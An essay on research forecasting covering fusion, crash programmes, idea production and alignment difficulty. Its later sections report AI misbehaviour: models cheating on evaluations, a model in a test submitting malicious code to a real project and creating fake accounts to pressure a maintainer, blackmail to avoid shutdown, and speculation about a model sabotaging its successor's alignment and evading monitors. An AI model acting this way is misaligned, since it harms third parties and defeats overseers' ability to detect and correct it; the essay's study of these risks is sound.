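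Some of the surprises were helpful. In 1982, researchers in Germany found that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating is strong enough. ITER's design relies on this state, called high-confinement mode, which nobody writing a schedule in 1976 could have planned for. According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), physicists only recently found a reliable way to predict how much heating is needed to reach it.

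Two further problems would have remained even with a perfect plasma:

- **Materials:** The neutrons carry 80% of the energy and gradually damage the walls of the reactor. No existing facility can expose materials to such neutrons at the intensity and for the length of time a power plant would.
- **Tritium:** Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, and the world's civilian supply is only some 25 to 30 kilograms. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, so it would have to make its own from lithium. Nobody has yet done this on the scale a plant needs.

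More money would probably have helped most with these two, since researchers have wanted a powerful neutron source for decades and one is only now under construction, in Spain. It would have helped less with inventions from outside the field. SPARC's magnets use a class of superconductors discovered in 1986, and manufacturers needed many more years to turn them into long, reliable tapes. Low funding probably delayed fusion by many years, but the dates in the 1976 plan still look too early.

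The budget argument is also based only on the American programme. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union all ran large programmes, and China has recently become one of the biggest spenders. *Fusion Power’s Newest Problem Is People Secretly Making Nukes* (Phelan, 2026) links to an estimate that China put at least $6.5 billion of public money into fusion between 2023 and 2025.

### ITER's schedules

ITER is a tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. Its goal is a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity. Its managers have published several schedules, which makes it possible to compare forecasts for a single machine.

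| Schedule from | First plasma | Wait until first plasma | First use of deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | Early 2020s |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | 2039 |

Over 18 years, the planned date for first plasma slipped by 18 years. This comparison slightly overstates the delay, because the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the earlier plans required. The date for fusion with tritium doesn't have this problem, and it has slipped nearly as fast. It was 17 years away in 2010 and 15 years away in 2024.

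These delays came mostly from manufacturing problems rather than plasma physics. Some parts of the vessel arrived with the wrong dimensions, cooling pipes cracked, and the pandemic held up factories. Dividing the manufacturing among seven partners made these problems harder to manage. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put the estimated cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. The full €25.8 billion would pay for about 100,000 person-years at €250,000 each, but much of the money goes on steel, magnets and buildings.

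The 2024 schedule has held so far. By July 2026 the sixth of the nine modules that form the plasma chamber was in place, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed in November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the last two. These installations are better evidence that the schedule can be met than another promise would be, although most of the work before 2034 remains.

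### Private machines in late 2026

Private companies promise results much sooner than ITER does. The best funded is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which spun out of MIT in 2018 and has raised about $4 billion. Its tokamak, SPARC, is far smaller than ITER but has stronger magnets. These should let it hold a plasma four times as dense as ITER's, so it can reach a similar triple product with about a fifth of the confinement time.

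CFS originally expected SPARC to pass breakeven in 2025, but by 2025 the projected date was 2027. In August 2026, Shankland (2026) of CFS wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would be the next machine after NIF to pass breakeven. August (2026) reported in *Less Than 10 Years?* that CFS has also applied to connect a power plant to the American grid in the 2030s. CFS is therefore planning the plant before SPARC has shown that the design works, which saves time if SPARC succeeds but could be very expensive if it doesn't.

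Other companies have missed dates too:

- Helion said in 2021 that its next machine would produce more electricity than it used in 2024. The machine only started up around the end of that year. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.
- General Fusion announced in 2023 that it would heat a plasma to 100 million degrees by 2025. It passed about 12 million degrees in October 2026, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026).
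- Tokamak Energy aimed for 100 million degrees in 2018 and got there in 2022.

Pacific Fusion is too young to have such a record. It broke ground on a research site in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026).

Delays of two to four years are short by ITER's standards, but most of these dates were for single experiments, not working plants. The companies also have further to go than one might expect from their funding. The best triple product from a private machine in the 2025 compilation is Tokamak Energy's 6.3 × 10^18, less than a hundredth of what TFTR achieved in 1995. SPARC would have to beat that private record about a thousandfold. CFS has good reason to think this is possible, because it is building a type of machine that physicists have studied for over 50 years.

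Governments have become more careful about dates, though headlines have not always been as precise. In December 2026 the European Commission published its first fusion strategy. The headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) described it as "pledging power plants and pilot facilities by 2034". Feore explains that 2034 is the deadline for the rules, industry and finance that companies would need to build the first plants, not for producing electricity.

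For comparison, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, counting from 1955, gives a 12% chance (10/81) of a usable solution in the next ten years. A forecaster can improve on this by looking at the steps that remain. SPARC has to work, and then somebody has to build a plant, breed tritium in it and run it for long enough to learn what the electricity costs. If SPARC fails or is late, a working plant by 2036 is very unlikely. If it succeeds on schedule, 12% is probably too low.

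### The four dates

| Problem | Stated precisely | Solved in principle | Solved usably | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from controlled fusion | 1955 | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet |

The first two dates are 67 years apart. Lawson set the threshold for a useful reactor at a gain of 2, which NIF first passed in February 2024. A strict reader would also leave the second date blank, because the problem was to produce electricity, and no fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it used.

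## How much faster problems yield when more people work on them

Fusion's supporters say that more money would have shortened the wait. Money mostly buys people and equipment, and economists have a formula for how much faster research goes when more people do it. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

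The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make the next ones easier; for example, faster computers help engineers design chips. When φ is negative, each further step takes more work because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. When φ is 1, a constant number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year.

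Suppose λ is 0.5 and a team doubles in size. Its speed rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so a fixed step takes 1/1.41 = 71% of the time, a saving of 29%. Other values give very different results:

| λ | Gain in speed from doubling the staff | Time saved on a fixed step | Staff needed to halve the time | Person-years used when the time is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 2 times | Same as before |
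| 0.75 | 68% | 41% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 15% | 13% | 32 times | 16 times |

The last row may be the most realistic. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. But many of these estimates compare whole countries, and a single problem could behave differently. The value probably also depends on how fast the field grows, since a field that doubles in a year has to hire people with little relevant training.

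### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to measure researchers' productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It divides the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers.

The main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth held steady at 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed an 18th as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. The 18-fold figure depends on which companies' spending is counted. A narrow definition of chip research gives an 8-fold rise and a broad one 26-fold, while Intel's spending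 alone gives 347-fold.

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the whole American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Critics have objected to measuring progress by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it unsurprising that doubling a chip's density takes more people when the chip is already millions of times denser. At a doubling every two years, density rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one added over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right measure for fusion, where physicists had to raise the triple product by one factor of ten after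 another, but there is no such scale for progress on a conjecture.

The blog Nintil suspected that the result reflected one inefficient company, because Intel dominates the spending data. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's grew only 2.4-fold. The blog redid the calculation without Intel, using the chip manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip-making equipment. Effort had still risen about eightfold in 20 years, so the blog concluded that the result stands.

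A newer objection comes from using patents to measure ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth declined after allowing for their patents. If this is right, extra researchers still produce ideas at the old rate, but something else limits the benefit. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this matters for anyone who expects AI to bring rapid growth by doing the work of many researchers. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, though, because changes in the law and in company strategy affect how many a firm files.

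A more basic limit is that a government can't predict from forty years of chip data what a crash programme would achieve. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when effort and technology both grow steadily, technology's growth rate divided by effort's equals λ/(1 − φ). For Moore's law this ratio is about 35/6.8, or 5, which fits λ = 1 with φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2 with φ = 0.96 equally well. Suddenly doubling the staff would have doubled the speed of progress in the first case and raised it by 15% in the second.

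Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, put the average φ below but close to 1, which is compatible with both pairs and so doesn't decide between them. Better statistics may not help much. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean effort makes no difference. The most likely reason is bad data. Bloom and colleagues gave up on several cases, including the falling price of light, because they could not work out whose research to count.

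Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a more pessimistic result in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, which analyses 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but their index of knowledge rose by about the same amount each year. Taken literally, this means that publishing more papers each year has not increased the amount of knowledge added each year.

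The index probably makes this outcome unavoidable. It measures how much citations organise the literature, as the difference between two entropies, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of papers. When the number of papers grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly, so the index could not have kept up exponential growth whatever scientists discovered. Kang and colleagues also looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they had taken to prove. That check doesn't depend on the index, but, like the *New Scientist* estimate for P versus NP, it leaves out every conjecture that is still open.

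### What crash programmes had in common

Governments have occasionally run something close to the experiment that the chip data lack, by putting many people and a lot of money into one goal. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) gives the costs of the first two programmes below. The third is the Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA. *Human Genome Project*, from its American sponsor, the genome research institute NHGRI, describes the programme.

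| Programme | Duration | Cost at the time | Peak staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | 1942–1946; first test in 1945 | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | About 125,000 |
| Apollo (moon landing) | 1960–1973; first landing in 1969 | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | About 400,000 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | No peak figure; thousands of researchers took part |

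The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years. Most of their staff built and ran factories or worked for contractors that made rocket parts, rather than doing research.

In all three cases, scientists had established that the goal was possible in principle before most of the money arrived. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and had estimated by 1941 how much uranium a bomb would need. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, the same month President Roosevelt gave final approval to build the bomb. Apollo relied on laws of motion from the 17th century, and a Soviet astronaut had already orbited the Earth when Congress decided to fund the program in 1961. For the genome, the National Institutes of Health's *Human Genome Project* dates methods of reading DNA to the mid-1970s, about 15 years before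 the genome project began.

Large uncertainties remained, but money could reduce most of them. Nobody knew in 1942 whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so the Manhattan Project built plants for both. This wasted person-years but saved time. In 1944 the physicists found that their plutonium would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned, and they reorganised the laboratory around a harder one. The project cost about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million.

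The genome project increased its spending much more gradually. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows American funding rising from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003. About half of the funding since 1988 came in the last five years. By then researchers had greatly improved the original sequencing method, so each dollar paid for more sequencing. The project finished two years early, but with 8% of the genome missing. Other researchers completed the sequence 19 years later, in 2022.

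The American "war on cancer" began without comparable knowledge. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, biologists did not yet know how cancer starts, though campaigners had called for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly quadrupled by 1980, before adjusting for inflation. It was only in 1976 that Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal animal cell. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

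The campaign missed its own deadline, but the money probably paid for some of the biology that later treatments needed. Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per cancer publication rose until the mid-1980s, so research was becoming more productive during the campaign's first decade. Between 1985 and 2006, however, the benefit of each clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people to just over one.

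From 1975 to 1980 the American government spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars on energy research, the same as Apollo's average, but got weaker results. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to conflicting goals, since the new technologies were supposed to be cheap, clean and varied all at once. Energy research also depended on private companies wanting a new fuel, whereas the government could decide to use a bomb or a moon rocket whatever the price.

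These examples suggest that a crash programme works best when it starts from known principles, has one clear goal and can use the result itself. They are weak evidence, since people remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. Nobody knows how long either goal would have taken with a tenth of the staff, so we can't estimate λ from them.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even unlimited money can't eliminate delays when each step of the research needs the result of the one before. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that this is true of much alignment research. His example assumes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 consist of five-year pieces that people can do in parallel and 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

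Forty people could complete all of this in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. A thousand people would also need 25 years. In this example λ is close to 1 for a small team and drops to zero once the team reaches 40, so a forecaster who measured λ in a small field and assumed it was constant would be badly wrong. Soares points out that if powerful AI were 26 years away, work that brought it two years closer would be fatal even if that work also completed all 900 of the other person-years.

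Soares expects the conceptual work to be the slow part. He thinks new theories often need someone to spend years rebuilding a field's basic ideas, and sometimes a new generation that learned the old ideas without becoming attached to them. Observing how AI systems behave is much easier to divide among many people. However, the numbers in his example are invented, and he offers historical impressions rather than measurements.

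One reader of the post objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. Someone replied that this was true, but that alignment was still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. The crash programmes above fit that reply, since each began with the theory largely in place. Another reader thought researchers might not have to finish the theory first, because rough practical methods might be enough to align AI systems of moderate ability, which could then help align the next ones.

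A third objection is that researchers can't tell in advance which pieces will be slow. They may have to try many directions in parallel to find out, so work that looks easy to divide could still save serial time. Experts also disagree on the general question. The forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* attributes the view that it is less parallelizable to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and links to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject that view.

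Even if Soares is right, people who start long before the deadline may work on the wrong part of the problem. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He also saw a reason to start early, because serial research is like building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next. He was less certain about serial work than about the other factors he considered, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

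The cases in earlier sections include much longer sequences. Fusion physicists needed the results from one generation of tokamaks before they could design the next, and each took about a decade to build. Protein researchers had to wait for experimenters to collect structures, although more experimenters could have shortened that wait. Faster thinking would speed up a sequence of ideas much more than it would speed up the construction of a reactor. The AI agents that checked Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days had to prove many results in order, but each step took them very little time.

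### What AI labour has sped up so far

AI agents let a field add researchers without training them, and the effect has varied greatly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* compares public records of discovery in several fields up to August 2026. Besides the lists of mathematical problems, it covers security flaws in software and records for the efficiency of algorithms.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. The last column below shows the partial count for 2026 scaled up to a full year. cURL is a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet.

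| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to the date given | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI is confirmed to have found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft reports mention AI, but people who report flaws don't always say how they found them. The rise in reported flaws overstates the practical effect, because reports of more serious flaws generally rose less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all reported flaws.

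The seven efficiency records showed no clear change. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, as it had since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in one annual release and 0.6% faster in the latest. Nobody had beaten the October 2023 record in a contest to compress a fixed part of Wikipedia. AI contributed to two of the seven, both contests to train a neural network as quickly as possible, and cut the record in one by about 23%. But neither record improved unusually fast compared with its own history.

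METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because in January 2026 researchers had used a simple model to beat the best known results on five optimisation problems at trivial cost. It suggests four possible explanations:

- People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of its model for finding and fixing them.
- Language models may be better suited to some kinds of discovery than to others, either by nature or because of their training.
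- Companies may keep some discoveries secret. Google has said that an AI-designed improvement cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%, and there may be many others that nobody has announced.
- Poor data may hide an acceleration in some fields.

The last two explanations don't fit Stockfish well, because it is an open project and a tester plays each new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Secrecy could explain much more in AI training, where companies have a strong reason to protect their methods. Spending is a plausible explanation for the rest, but nobody has published comparable totals.

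Part of the difference may come from what the records count. Each flaw found in software adds one to the total, and a thousand agents can search a thousand files without getting in each other's way, so λ is close to 1, at least until the easy flaws run out. Each solved conjecture in mathematics also counts separately. An efficiency record improves only when someone beats the best existing method, so a thousand agents who all find the second-best method don't improve it. Quick testing can't explain the difference between the two groups, because anyone can also quickly measure whether a chess program has become stronger.

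### Five problems side by side

The table lists one problem from each of the five case sections. Where spending is the only evidence of effort, the table converts it to person-years at a rate of $250,000 per person-year.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Fully homomorphic encryption | Verified C compiler | Shape of a single protein | Electricity from fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated precisely | 1859 | 1978 | 1967 | 1972 | 1955 |
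| Solved in principle | 2026 | 2009 | 2006 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Solved usably | Does not apply | 2021, for a narrow task | About 2015 | 2021 | Not yet |
| In wide use | Does not apply | By 2025, for narrow tasks | Not yet | 2022 | Not yet |
| Known effort (person-years) | No count | About 80 in one US programme, after 2009 | 4, without the proof assistant | At most 136 at DeepMind; 68,000 for the data | About 100,000 for Europe's share of ITER |
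| Specification at the start | Yes | Yes, but later stricter | Only for sums; for C much later | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap test | Yes, for a proof written in Lean | For correct results, but not for security | Yes, a proof checker | Yes, once an experiment has found the shape | No |
| What unlocked it | AI models | Gentry's bootstrapping, then faster methods | Better proof assistants and a design in small steps | Data, neural networks and computing power | A large laser that made the fuel heat itself; electricity is still to come |

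Five hand-picked cases can't establish a base rate. The waits for a solution in principle run from 31 to 167 years, but the sample is biased because it includes only famous problems that someone eventually solved. The cases also can't show how much a specification helps, since all five problems had one at some stage. Fusion is the only one without a cheap test and is also the furthest from use, but the lack of a cheap test may not be the reason, since fusion also needs the largest machines. Comparing the effort figures would make spending look useless, because they count different things and harder problems attract more money.

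Even these few cases show that the size of the effort alone does not determine how long a problem takes. Four person-years of work completed a compiler proof after nearly four decades, while far greater spending on fusion has not yet produced a power plant. In at least three of the five cases, the decisive tools came largely from outside the field. Protein researchers did not invent neural networks, number theorists did not build the AI models that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people developed proof assistants for many purposes besides compilers. Doubling the number of protein researchers in 1995 would have produced more structures and better statistics, but it would not have made the computers of 2020 available any sooner.

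## Which of these problems alignment resembles

Of the five kinds of problem in the record, alignment most resembles cryptography. In both fields, researchers have to define success before they can show they have achieved it, and a system that passes every known test may still have a weakness nobody has thought to test for. But cryptographers have usually been able to replace a broken scheme, and experts disagree about whether AI developers will always get a second chance.

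All five kinds of problem had a specification sooner or later, and most had a cheap test of some sort. They differ more in whether anyone was working against the researchers, whether the target stayed fixed, and whether researchers could fail and try again:

| | Adversary | Fixed target | Room to fail and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures | No | Yes | Yes, since a wrong proof costs only time |
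| Cryptography | Yes | No, because attacks improve | Yes, but attackers keep the traffic they have recorded |
| Verified software | Only if it has to resist attack | No, because programs and processors change | Yes |
| Protein structures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion power | No | Yes | Yes, but each new tokamak takes about a decade |

### How hard people expect alignment to be

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) leaves open three scenarios for how hard alignment will be. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so developers must not build one. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best until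 very powerful systems exist. Good results before then can therefore do little to rule out the worst scenarios.

In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and Apollo to P versus NP. Hubinger considers most current models well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he would put alignment no higher than the steam engine. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have not yet met the parts they always expected to be difficult. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though one commenter thought it was probably much harder.

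The scale ranks problems by difficulty, which is a poor guide to how long they take to solve. Apollo took nine years to reach the moon, while the steam engine took well over a century to come into wide use.

Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In early 2025 he was nervous enough about the misbehaviour of new models to write an internal memo. By January 2026 he thought the problem increasingly looked solvable (Leike 2026, *Alignment is not solved*). Simple measures had worked better than he expected. His team had added some training data and prompts to stop misbehaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and in tests this behaviour fell to essentially zero. But he wrote that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced.

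Leike and Hubinger agree about current models, and both think nobody has solved alignment for much more capable ones. They differ mainly in how encouraging they find the easy part. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" in a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

### Is there an agreed specification?

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that people will have solved the problem if they have avoided a bad AI takeover, built superintelligent AI agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from some of the agents. This describes a good outcome, but a developer could not use it to check a model before release. Lawson's conditions for fusion, by contrast, gave physicists quantities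 they could measure on any machine.

Developers have written detailed documents about how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Narrow rules are easier to interpret and check. If a rule forbids a model from using passwords from outside a test environment, developers can check a log file to see whether the model broke it. Like a proof that software never crashes, such rules are precise but leave out most of what people want.

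Alignment may not require a complete written specification. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, replying to Hubinger's essay, argued that models learn a large and well-specified concept of goodness from human writing, so a short list of principles is enough to invoke it. AlphaFold 2 is a partial precedent, since it learned to predict protein structures from examples without anyone writing down the rules. But biologists could check its predictions against measured structures, and there is no comparable measurement of what people would want from a system that understands a situation better than they do.

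One exchange under the essay shows how far apart experts are. Hubinger had compared what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want after the same process, and thought the choice between them was close. A commenter answered that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to the human standard. Hubinger replied that the answer depended on how the reflection was set up, which a specification would have to define.

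### A target that moves

Unlike proteins, which fold the same way now as they did in 1972, the systems that researchers want to align change several times a year. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who helped define program obfuscation in 2001 and later joined OpenAI, observes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, a model that misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but does a hundred times as much work will cause ten times as many incidents.

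Many researchers plan to use each generation of models to supervise the next, so it matters whether the gap between generations is growing. Hubinger thinks it is, because he sees capabilities rising exponentially. A commenter who had worked on a capabilities index at Epoch AI objected that this depends on the units. The length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, and so did scores based on how often one model beats another. Hubinger answered that AI revenue was also growing exponentially, which suggests that the set of tasks AI can do is too. None of these measures directly shows how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, so the dispute remains open.

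Leike would avoid the moving target by having people build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves. People could still check the model's work, since alignment research is their own field, and the model could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

Others doubt that there is a single problem to solve. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety depends largely on how people use a system. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to sell shoes or to steal passwords. On this view, AI safety resembles software security, which companies maintain by fixing flaws for as long as anyone uses the product. This work has no completion date, so a forecaster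 would have to track the rate and severity of failures instead of filling in four dates.

This describes much of the everyday work well, including the steady effort to reduce cheating by AI agents. It seems a worse fit for the requirement that a system behave as intended when no one is checking. Developers either have a method that gives good grounds for confidence that a system meets this requirement or they don't, so it would be possible to date the first working method, even if people went on improving it for decades.

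### The model as an adversary

Alignment differs from problems such as proving a conjecture or controlling a plasma because AI models sometimes try to get around the researcher's methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

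A more serious case came to light in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

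Alignment has one advantage over cryptography, because developers train the potential adversary and can inspect and retrain it, while cryptographers have no such power over the people who attack their schemes. Garriga-Alonso adds that today's models reason much like the people whose writing they learned from, not like ruthless optimisers. He also points to experiments in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, detected deception very successfully.

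Hubinger agrees that misbehaviour has been easy to catch so far, because models have tended to state their bad intentions openly in their written reasoning. He expects more capable models to hide them better. He worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, because this would reward them for gathering resources and influence.

The evidence on detection has since moved in the direction he feared. In May 2026 AISI warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers are losing part of their advantage over cryptographers, though this does not show that models want to escape oversight.

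### Will there be a second chance?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment differs from past engineering problems because researchers can learn from failures only until an AI system is able to overpower humanity. After that point, they think, a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. Methods developed and tested beforehand would therefore have to work on the first attempt under new conditions. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

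The record gives them a good deal of support. Testing missed hundreds of mistakes in seL4, the web's security protocols needed two decades of repairs, and cryptographers broke nearly half of the designs in NIST's competition. Hardly any of these projects would have succeeded with only one full attempt.

A few hard technical projects have succeeded on the first full attempt. The United States used its uranium bomb in 1945 without a full test, and Apollo 11 landed on the first try. In both cases engineers understood the physics and could rehearse or test most of the parts separately. The parts also worked the same way in tests as in use, which researchers cannot assume of an AI model.

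Garriga-Alonso rejects the premise that there will be only one attempt. He writes that when a bridge falls, engineers use what they learn in the next one, and that AI developers can do the same because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. New models need enormous capital, and progress has been smooth. A well-aligned model can therefore help supervise its slightly more capable successor, which can then help supervise the next. He cites an experiment in which people without expert knowledge, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger model.

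Another commenter thought that this experiment worked because people and AI were good at different things. Once AI is better at everything, human supervisors may add little. Hubinger sees supervision by the previous model as the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, but says that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch problems.

Hubinger thinks there may be only one chance for a different reason. He agrees that a single model is unlikely to seize power suddenly. But a misaligned model that helps design its successor could make the successor loyal to it instead of to the developers. It might only have to reverse the sign of some experimental results, which takes little reasoning and so leaves little for a monitor to read. The developers would believe they had succeeded and see no reason to try again.

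The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice a failure in time, and counting past retries cannot settle that. The gap in OAEP's proof took years to find but only months to repair. So far AI developers have been in a good position to notice failures. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident, tightened its test environment and investigated the causes, which Anthropic also analyzed separately. But that model left fake accounts and malicious code behind, and it could not stop anyone from correcting the problem.

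### Does alignment have anything like CASP?

Protein researchers had a contest with hidden answers, blind assessment and a score that most of the field trusted. Alignment researchers have tests with some of these features. Leike considers automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. In an automated audit, one AI agent puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript.

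The closest public equivalent to CASP is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a security company, launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, much as CASP's organisers withheld structures. It also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

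One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
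|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
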